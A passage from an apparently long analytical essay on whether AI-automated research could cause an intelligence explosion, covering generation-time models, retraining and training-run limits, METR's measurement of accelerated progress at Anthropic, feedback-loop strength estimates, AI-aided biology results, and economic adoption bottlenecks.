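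Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's experiment logs without any training, and Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a laboratory can use. Each one might also become smarter, even if a laboratory can't use more of them. Like Lambert, though, Trammell worries that copies of one model think too much alike. He says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

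### The time it takes to go round the loop

Trammell's ceiling limits how much research can happen at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what he calls the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce the improvement that makes the next round of research better.

Most growth models leave it out. They use an equation such as $dA/dt=kA^{p}$, in which every improvement feeds back instantly. If $p$ is above 1, $A$ has a vertical asymptote, which means that it passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord calls this singular growth. In these models, all growth faster than exponential is singular, but this is a quirk of the formula. The equation $dA/dt=A\log A$ has the solution

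$$A(t)=A_0^{\,e^{t}}$$

which outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date.

Growth of this kind looks like a rare exception until the model includes generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Each round adds a finite amount, so $A$ can't become infinite, however large the improvements get. Let round $n$ take time $T_n$ and add $\Delta A_n$ to capability. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when

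$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty$$

If successive rounds of improvement take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ years, and so on, their total time has no limit, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement per round. But if the rounds shrink only slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, their total time is finite, and growth can become infinite within it even when each round adds less than the one before.

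The table compares three laboratories that double capability in every round and take six months for the first. One takes six months for every round. Another makes each round 25% shorter than the last, and the third does the same, except that no round can take less than one month.

| Rounds completed | Capability (start = 1) | Fixed six-month rounds | Rounds 25% shorter each time | 25% shorter, minimum one month |
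|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 | 30 months | 18.3 months | 18.3 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 60 months | 22.6 months | 23.8 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 120 months | 23.9 months | 33.8 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 24 months | Never |

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of AI improvement. Some rounds take seconds, as when an agent rewrites the software around itself, but he expects these to stop producing improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while rounds got shorter, settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

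This is a strong objection to forecasts of infinite growth but a much weaker one to short timelines. In the example with the one-month minimum, the laboratory's AI never becomes infinitely capable, but it does become a million times more capable in under three years. Ord himself points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. A minimum round length would rule out short timelines only if it were long and each round brought only a modest improvement.

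### Retraining from scratch

Training a new model is the most obvious step that may have a long minimum duration. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough research note, Tom Davidson estimates that a frontier training run takes about three months, compared with one to two years between major models. If each generation took twelve months of research and three of training, infinitely fast research would cut the total from fifteen months to three, a speed-up of only five times. To go faster, a company would also have to shorten the training.

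Davidson replies that better algorithms can shorten training runs. A company that doubles training efficiency can use the gain to train a smarter model, or it can train an equally good one in half the time. By his rough median estimate, software has to double about five times before research runs twice as fast. One more doubling halves the training time, so the whole cycle runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. Retraining delays the acceleration by about 20% but doesn't stop it. The delay is proportionally larger in aggressive scenarios. If research speed doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the requirement from one doubling to two.

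This argument assumes that training gets shorter gradually, as research speeds up. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training runs still last 100 or 30 days. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI continuously. The table shows the number of months until software becomes infinitely good, an end point Davidson uses only for convenience.

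| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not simulated | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Chan and colleagues' averages imply about 2.6 doublings, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long, but a delay of 7 to 11 months hardly changes a forecast measured in years. The simulation may understate the delay, however, because it assumes that the model improves every day. If a company had to finish one run before starting the next, each generation would take some minimum time, which would rule out the infinite end point.

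Training runs of fixed length would still allow fast progress if researchers kept finding improvements while they waited. If software became twice as good every month, it would be eight times better after a three-month run. A company that built all those gains into each new model would achieve a 4,096-fold improvement in a year without shortening its runs. But its researchers would become more capable only four times a year, so they would have to keep up that rate of discovery between upgrades.

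### How long companies train

So far, training runs have been getting longer. According to Epoch AI, the runs of notable models have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, and those of frontier language models by an estimated factor of 1.4 a year in 2025. Companies have therefore been moving away from the short runs that a gradual acceleration would need.

There is an economic limit to this trend. A company that wants the best possible model by a fixed date $S$ can start at once or wait for better technology. If the computation it gets per day of training grows at rate $g$ and it starts at time $s$, the run contains a total amount of computation proportional to

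$$e^{gs}(S-s)$$

This is largest when the run lasts $1/g$ years. Any longer run would lose to a rival that started later with better technology. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* uses this derivation to get a limit of 42.6 months if only hardware improves ($g = 0.281$). Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* also counted growing budgets, which lowered the limit to about nine months. Its 2025 update counted hardware and software progress instead and found a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. On that estimate, runs would stop getting longer around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

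The same formula also supports the proponents' case, because faster progress shortens the longest run worth starting, which is always about 1.44 times the technology's doubling time. If software alone doubled every month, as it might just after full automation, that limit would be about 44 days. Companies would then have a strong reason to shorten their runs, so the past trend towards longer ones is weak evidence about what would happen during an explosion.

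It is unclear whether companies could shorten training runs enough. They have mostly increased training compute by adding chips. The first transformer trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 chips and two months, according to an Epoch AI post copied on Longterm Wiki. More chips have to exchange more data every second, which limits how many can usefully be used in a run of a given length. Training updates must also happen in order, since each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread training over enough chips.

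### Ways round the wait

A company may not need to train each new model from scratch. A commenter on *The Longest Training Run* noted that developers regularly save partly trained models and can resume training later with an improved method. Davidson adds that better prompts, tools and running efficiency need no retraining, and that fine-tuning might also spread new ideas quickly. He thinks such improvements might allow a very fast takeoff. This reply works well for small changes, but a radically different model design might not be able to reuse the old parameters, and improvements to a fixed model could run out. Proponents would need to show that updates alone can keep raising research ability over many rounds.

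Faster thinking can speed up work that has to happen in order, which extra researchers can't do. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many problems in reasoning and decision-making need more sequential computation, and that adding parallel computation isn't enough. But faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. If a cycle consists of 90 days of thinking and coding followed by 30 days of experiments, thinking ten times faster reduces it from 120 days to 39, and no speed of thought gets it below 30. Reducing it further requires faster experiments, which Trammell thinks require new technology such as faster chips.

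Smaller experiments are another way to cut the wait. The fastest NanoGPT runs take under two minutes, so more than 700 could follow one another in a single day. At that size, having to run experiments one after another hardly matters. Waiting becomes a problem when a company has to confirm that a discovery works in a large model, especially since some of the most valuable past improvements helped far more at large scale. If small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones, a company could reserve its long runs for the models it wants to use, but it would still have to wait for a more capable generation of researchers.

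### What nobody has measured

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measuring each group's progress in a fixed time. This would show at what group size agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. METR's test on NanoGPT varied how much agents could spend, so it didn't isolate the effect of group size. The history of the NanoGPT speedrun might also show how much of the work had to happen in order. Separate teams could have made improvements at the same time if those improvements help independently, but probably not if they only work on top of earlier ones.

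Measuring progress alone won't settle how an intelligence explosion would end. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without reaching an asymptote. He wants frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Those reports would show how long a generation takes now, but not how short it could get. To find that minimum, a company would have to train the same large model on more and more chips until adding chips stopped saving time. No frontier company appears to have published such a test.

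## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

If AI systems were already improving their successors through a strong feedback loop, progress should be getting faster by now. In a September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's arguments was that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up.

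Testing this is hard because people often confuse four measures of AI's contribution: the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of individual researchers, the output of a whole laboratory, and the rate at which models improve. Suppose AI agents write 90% of an engineer's code. She might get twice as much done, her company might produce 30% more useful research, and its models might improve 15% faster. These figures are invented, but all four could be true at once. Companies tend to announce the first two measures, while the objection concerns the last.

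### Code and tasks handed over to AI

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but that share doesn't measure how much more the company achieves. Some of the work isn't coding. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which an AI may not be able to do for some time.

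Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

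Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model overrated AI's contribution, the 26% would be too high, though the trend would be less distorted if the model overrated it equally every month.

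The index can also rise much faster than output, because it gives a task no weight until the task moves from AL3 to AL4, then counts it in full. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of the company's work to that level. Most of the remaining work is at AL3, so the index could jump again without a comparable increase in research output.

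### What individual researchers gain

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is a useful baseline for measuring changes since then.

Most of the newer evidence is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, who put their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a survey of Anthropic staff, who reported roughly fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that by autumn, Anthropic employees with access to its best unreleased model told METR in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before.

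There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey from an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR had earlier found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI sped up Anthropic employees' work by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also suggests that employees who have thought carefully about the question would choose a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

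Another estimate of uplift starts from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good as before, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' total output under any standard economic model. His colleagues partly disagree with him.

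A simple case shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research output is the square root of the product of code and all other inputs. With eight times the code and no change in the other inputs, output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. But if agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles.

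A reply to Kwa's post raises a more serious problem. Faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team may find good ones about as often as before. The reply also considers the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, if coding used to take half the time, making it instant would only double the useful code, because the other work would fill all the time saved. An eightfold rise in merged lines therefore means either that research is more flexible than that or that much of the extra code has little value, and we can't tell which from the line count.

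### From faster engineers to faster progress

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI has made engineering about 1.6 times faster but AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. These estimates imply that a 1% gain in engineering speed adds about 0.3% to the pace of progress, since $1.6^{0.3}$ is about 1.15. This is close to what Ho and Whitfill's weights would suggest, which assign a third of research effort to labour and the rest to experimental compute.

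If the same exponent held for larger gains, a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.5 times faster, and a twelvefold uplift about 2.1 times faster. The exponent would be lower if chips became the bottleneck, and self-reports are probably too high. Still, the calculation shows how individuals can become much more productive while the laboratory as a whole speeds up fairly modestly.

It also means that the absence of a dramatic acceleration was weak evidence against the loop, because a 15% speed-up in early 2026 would have been almost impossible to see in noisy benchmark scores.

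### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The best evidence on the last of the four measures came out after Naam's post. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, these scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

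Outsiders had already noticed a jump with Mythos Preview, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether it was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, that the public models alone could still fit one jump followed by the old rate of progress, but the unreleased internal models can't. Anyone relying on public releases, as Naam had to, was therefore using data that understated the recent pace.

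METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives a speed-up from AI of a factor of about 1.7, which the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. But better data, more staff or more experiments could still have contributed, and the 80% guess could be far off.

Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help competitors go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how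 much, and he has promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

Anthropic's own position has been less clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. The unpublished version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The errors in these estimates are too large to meaningfully distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

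The difference matters to Anthropic because its safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

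The acceleration also surprised forecasters. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. A 1.9-fold rise in one company's benchmark scores is a smaller change, measured differently, but it happened within about a year of those forecasts.

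Progress at one leading company does appear to have accelerated, so the simplest version of the objection no longer holds there, but a weaker version does. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, which is where critics expect AI to improve most easily. A single increase in speed also doesn't show that the loop can keep increasing it.

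### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They combine researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort $R$. Acceleration then sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so this term is 1. The last term is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which gives an elasticity of about 6.5, meaning that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.

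The remaining middle term, the effect of better AI on research effort, has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. This means research effort must rise by roughly 15% for each extra ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues begin with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI now multiplies research effort by four, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain per point is

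$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. The two halves of the calculation don't quite match, because the staff who reported a fourfold gain were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI's newer best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the first term becomes $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1, and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% per point, which the estimated 9% exceeds.

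| AI's effect on research effort over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength, efficiency up 3-fold a year | Loop strength, efficiency up 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the bottom right figure is above one, and it depends on research effort still tripling each year. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the loop would be too weak again. That is plausible, since the computation companies give their own coding agents has been growing extremely fast.

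The fourfold figure is also very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It describes only people's productivity, while research effort also depends on experimental compute. Using the exponent of 0.3 from above, a fourfold gain in productivity would raise research effort only about 1.5 times. The loop strength would then be 0.17, or 0.35 with tenfold growth in efficiency.

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who helped write the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements matter, because plausible changes to two or three of them can put the loop on either side of the threshold.

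### Whether faster progress will keep getting faster

Naam estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, within the range of these calculations. This can be compared with METR's finding because even a loop that can't sustain itself speeds up progress.

Suppose growing budgets, staff and chips would raise capability by 1% without any feedback, and the loop has strength $s$. The first 1% leads to research that adds another $s$ per cent, which leads to a further $s^2$ per cent, and so on. If $s$ stays constant and below one, the eventual speed-up is

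$$1+s+s^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-s}$$

With a loop strength of 0.5, the pace of progress would therefore double and then stay constant as long as outside inputs kept growing at the same rate. Such a loop would produce the kind of acceleration METR observed without leading to an explosion.

On Naam's figures, the eventual speed-up would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times. If AI has made progress 1.7 times faster and that rate lasts, $s$ is about 0.41, and the loop would have to become about 2.4 times stronger, rather than 5 to 10 times. METR's interval for the overall acceleration, again attributing 80% of it to AI, puts the required strengthening at about 1.7 to 3.5 times. These estimates all assume that the speed-up has settled. If a new generation of agents caused a one-off burst of easy improvements, $s$ is lower, but if the agents' full effects have yet to appear, it is higher.

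Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The dispute is about whether the acceleration compounds, and it doesn't if the feedback loop has a constant strength below one.

The best reply to Naam is that the strength isn't constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 ECI points can hide such a rise. For example, if research effort had grown to 1.5 times its starting level over the first 12 points and to four times its starting level by the 16th, the average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last four points would be about 28% a point, well above the threshold.

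Anthropic's two staff polls provide a very rough check. Self-reported productivity doubled between them, from about sixfold to twelvefold. If employees exaggerated by the same factor both times, the exaggeration cancels out. A doubling meets the threshold of 15% per ECI point only if the models gained no more than 4.5 points between the polls. That would take about three and a half months at the pace before the acceleration, 15 points a year, and less than two months at 1.9 times that pace. The polls were a few months apart, so the productivity gain per point was probably below 15%, though it could well have been above the 7% threshold that applies if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Counting only the part of research that depends on people would lower the gain per point further.

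METR's findings don't address Naam's other arguments. According to noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that research has diminishing returns and that each further acceleration needs exponentially more compute and money. He has since argued that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. If they are right, part of the recent speed depends on budgets that can't keep growing at their present rate.

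Dwarkesh Patel thinks persistence and many easy improvements will change AI research as suddenly as mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The comparison works best for research that a program can score. METR reported some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic, but most of the acceleration so far has come from people using AI as an assistant.

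Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to directly measure the benefit from extra capability, the least certain term in their equation. A company could give some teams its current model and others one that scores eight points lower, then compare how much useful research each group produces. The teams with the better model should get about 3.4 times as much done at the 15% threshold, and about twice as much at 9% a point. Even a fairly noisy trial could distinguish those results, and repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the loop is getting stronger.

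## Physical experiments and adoption outside the AI labs

Even if an AI company automated its research and its models became far more capable within a year, the world outside might still look much the same. A better model could propose a new drug in an afternoon, but somebody would have to make the drug, test it on patients and convince a regulator that it works. Some critics therefore expect the effects to take decades to spread.

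### From a DNA search to a treatment

A recent discovery shows how AI and people divided the work at the start of this process. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic opened a biology lab to test whether general AI models could speed up basic research. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the lab's first result, which Claude reached with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. They asked it to search public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

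About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating DNA sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Claude spotted the repeats and a second protein, whose function is unknown. Anthropic named the system ART.

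People did all the laboratory work. They built the system and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* says this validates Claude's hypothesis, which is too strong, because the result shows that the repeats are active but not what they are for. Anthropic doesn't know what the system does, although its first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, adds that the system may turn out to have no use in biology.

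Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also questions whether Claude made the discovery by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. His team had worked on ART and related molecules for four years without publishing, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, which cites The New York Times. They had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three of those years and had given the models important findings about the enzyme. Anthropic replies that it knew of no published description of ART, that it did not train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists cannot see users' conversations.

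Outsiders can't determine whether Claude had help, but the answer matters less for timelines than it might seem. Even if Claude had no help, it did in a day a search that would take an expert weeks or months. Comparing Claude's 21 hours with the Copenhagen team's four years would be misleading, because those four years presumably included a lot of laboratory work, which Claude didn't do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that ART might lead to a new gene-editing mechanism for use in gene therapy. If it did, most of the work would still lie ahead:

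| Step | What better AI could shorten | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | Almost everything | Collecting DNA sequences |
| Working out its function | Choosing experiments, analysing results | Making DNA, growing cells |
| Developing a therapy | Designing molecules | Testing each version in cells and animals |
| Clinical trials | Designing trials, finding patients | Waiting for benefits and side effects |
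| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Legal procedures |
| Use in hospitals | Planning production | Building plants, training staff, arranging payment |

Suppose the search normally takes three months and the later steps take ten years. Cutting the search to a day shortens the whole process by about 2%. If four of the ten years go to design and analysis, and AI makes that work ten times faster, the later steps still take 6.4 years. According to a second-hand account in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who helped develop the GLP-1 drugs, holds a similar view. She thought some phases of developing a molecule might fall from four years to one, but she and Amodei agreed that a whole programme would be hard to finish in less than several years.

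Clinical trials are the hardest part to speed up. If a treatment is supposed to prevent relapse for five years, the direct way to test it is to follow patients for five years. AI might discover an early sign that predicts relapse, such as a change in the blood. Researchers could use it to shorten later trials, but only after long-term data showed that the sign was reliable.

### Getting more from each experiment

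Proponents reply that better AI can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a target as many drugs do. Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22–35% of its designs bound, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. Two outside firms made and tested the designs, which makes the result more credible.

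If a share $p$ of designs works, and each succeeds or fails independently, the number a laboratory must test for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

$n$ is between 19 and 29 at the typical rates, and between 7 and 13 at Claude's. Testing fewer designs saves money, but not necessarily much time, because a laboratory can test them all in one batch. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that physical testing still takes weeks, whatever the software. A project saves more time when good results from one batch make further batches unnecessary. If it needs two six-week rounds instead of five, it finishes 18 weeks earlier.

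AI can also cut the time between experiments. In another test, Claude Opus 5 turned raw measurements of chemical samples into finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. Its purity results agreed with the contract laboratory's (96.4% and 96.33%).

Simulation could replace some experiments entirely. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already spares biologists many slow measurements. But it learned from structures that scientists had spent decades determining in laboratories. There is no comparable dataset on how thousands of new drugs affect people over many years, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence that AI could soon simulate a clinical trial.

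### Slow adoption

Even a finished invention changes little until people use it, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, the adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of industries around them. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and jobs around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale, with the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous.

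*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives more recent examples. In 2005, self-driving vehicles competed in a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, and more than twenty years later the technology is still spreading. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, with no lasting acceleration from electricity, computers or the internet.

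But AI could be easier to adopt than electric motors. A system that can do a remote employee's whole job can use the same software, attend the same meetings and take the same instructions, so a company wouldn't have to redesign itself first. In a later joint statement with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become rather than how fast people will adopt it. Hospitals and courts could still refuse to let even a very capable system work unsupervised.

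Ege Erdil reached a similar forecast for different reasons in his 2025 essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He doubted that better software alone could cause an explosion, and expected the abilities AI still lacked to need much more compute. He has also argued that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work across the economy rather than by speeding up research. The growth in time horizons since then weakens his argument about missing abilities, at least in software. It provides little evidence about ordinary work, much of which is physical or depends on context that AI doesn't have.

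The forecast depends heavily on how fast adoption grows. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI companies together earned $100 billion now and tripled it every year, roughly the recent pace at AI labs, their revenue would match all wages in less than six years. If revenue grew by half each year, it would take about fifteen. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since cheap AI could do a lot of work for little money, but growth near the recent pace is hard to reconcile with a transition lasting several decades. A critic has to argue that adoption will slow sharply once AI companies have won the customers who are easiest to serve.

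Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity disagree widely. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical assumptions and got 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the first estimate would raise productivity by less than 1% and the second by about 7%. Neither is close to an industrial revolution, but both estimates predate agents that can work on their own for hours.

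### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents the most developed version of the economic objection. It extends the argument about complementary research tasks to the whole economy, where the "weak links" that limit output might be caring for a confused patient or rewiring a house.

Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

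$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, or about one-third of GDP.

| σ | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

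Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, even infinitely productive cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth richer.

However, the calculation leaves out that the people who used to do cognitive work would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, the total gain would be about 48%. Retraining office workers as electricians or nurses would take years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run. Even the larger gain would happen only once, and it falls well short of explosive growth.

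Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. Automation produces more ideas, which make further automation possible. In one scenario, where machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Jones's newer simulation raises the growth rate in 2040 to 13%. At that rate the economy would double in less than six years, which many people would call transformative. So growth can become transformative even in a model with many weak links, but it takes well over a decade.

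The data behind these scenarios are weak. Nobody has good records of which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". They infer that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

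A proponent can also object that neither scenario describes AI after an explosion. Computers got faster for decades but still needed people to write programs for each new task, while a general AI system could learn many tasks at once. History would then be a poor guide to how quickly the weak links disappear.

### A singularity within six years

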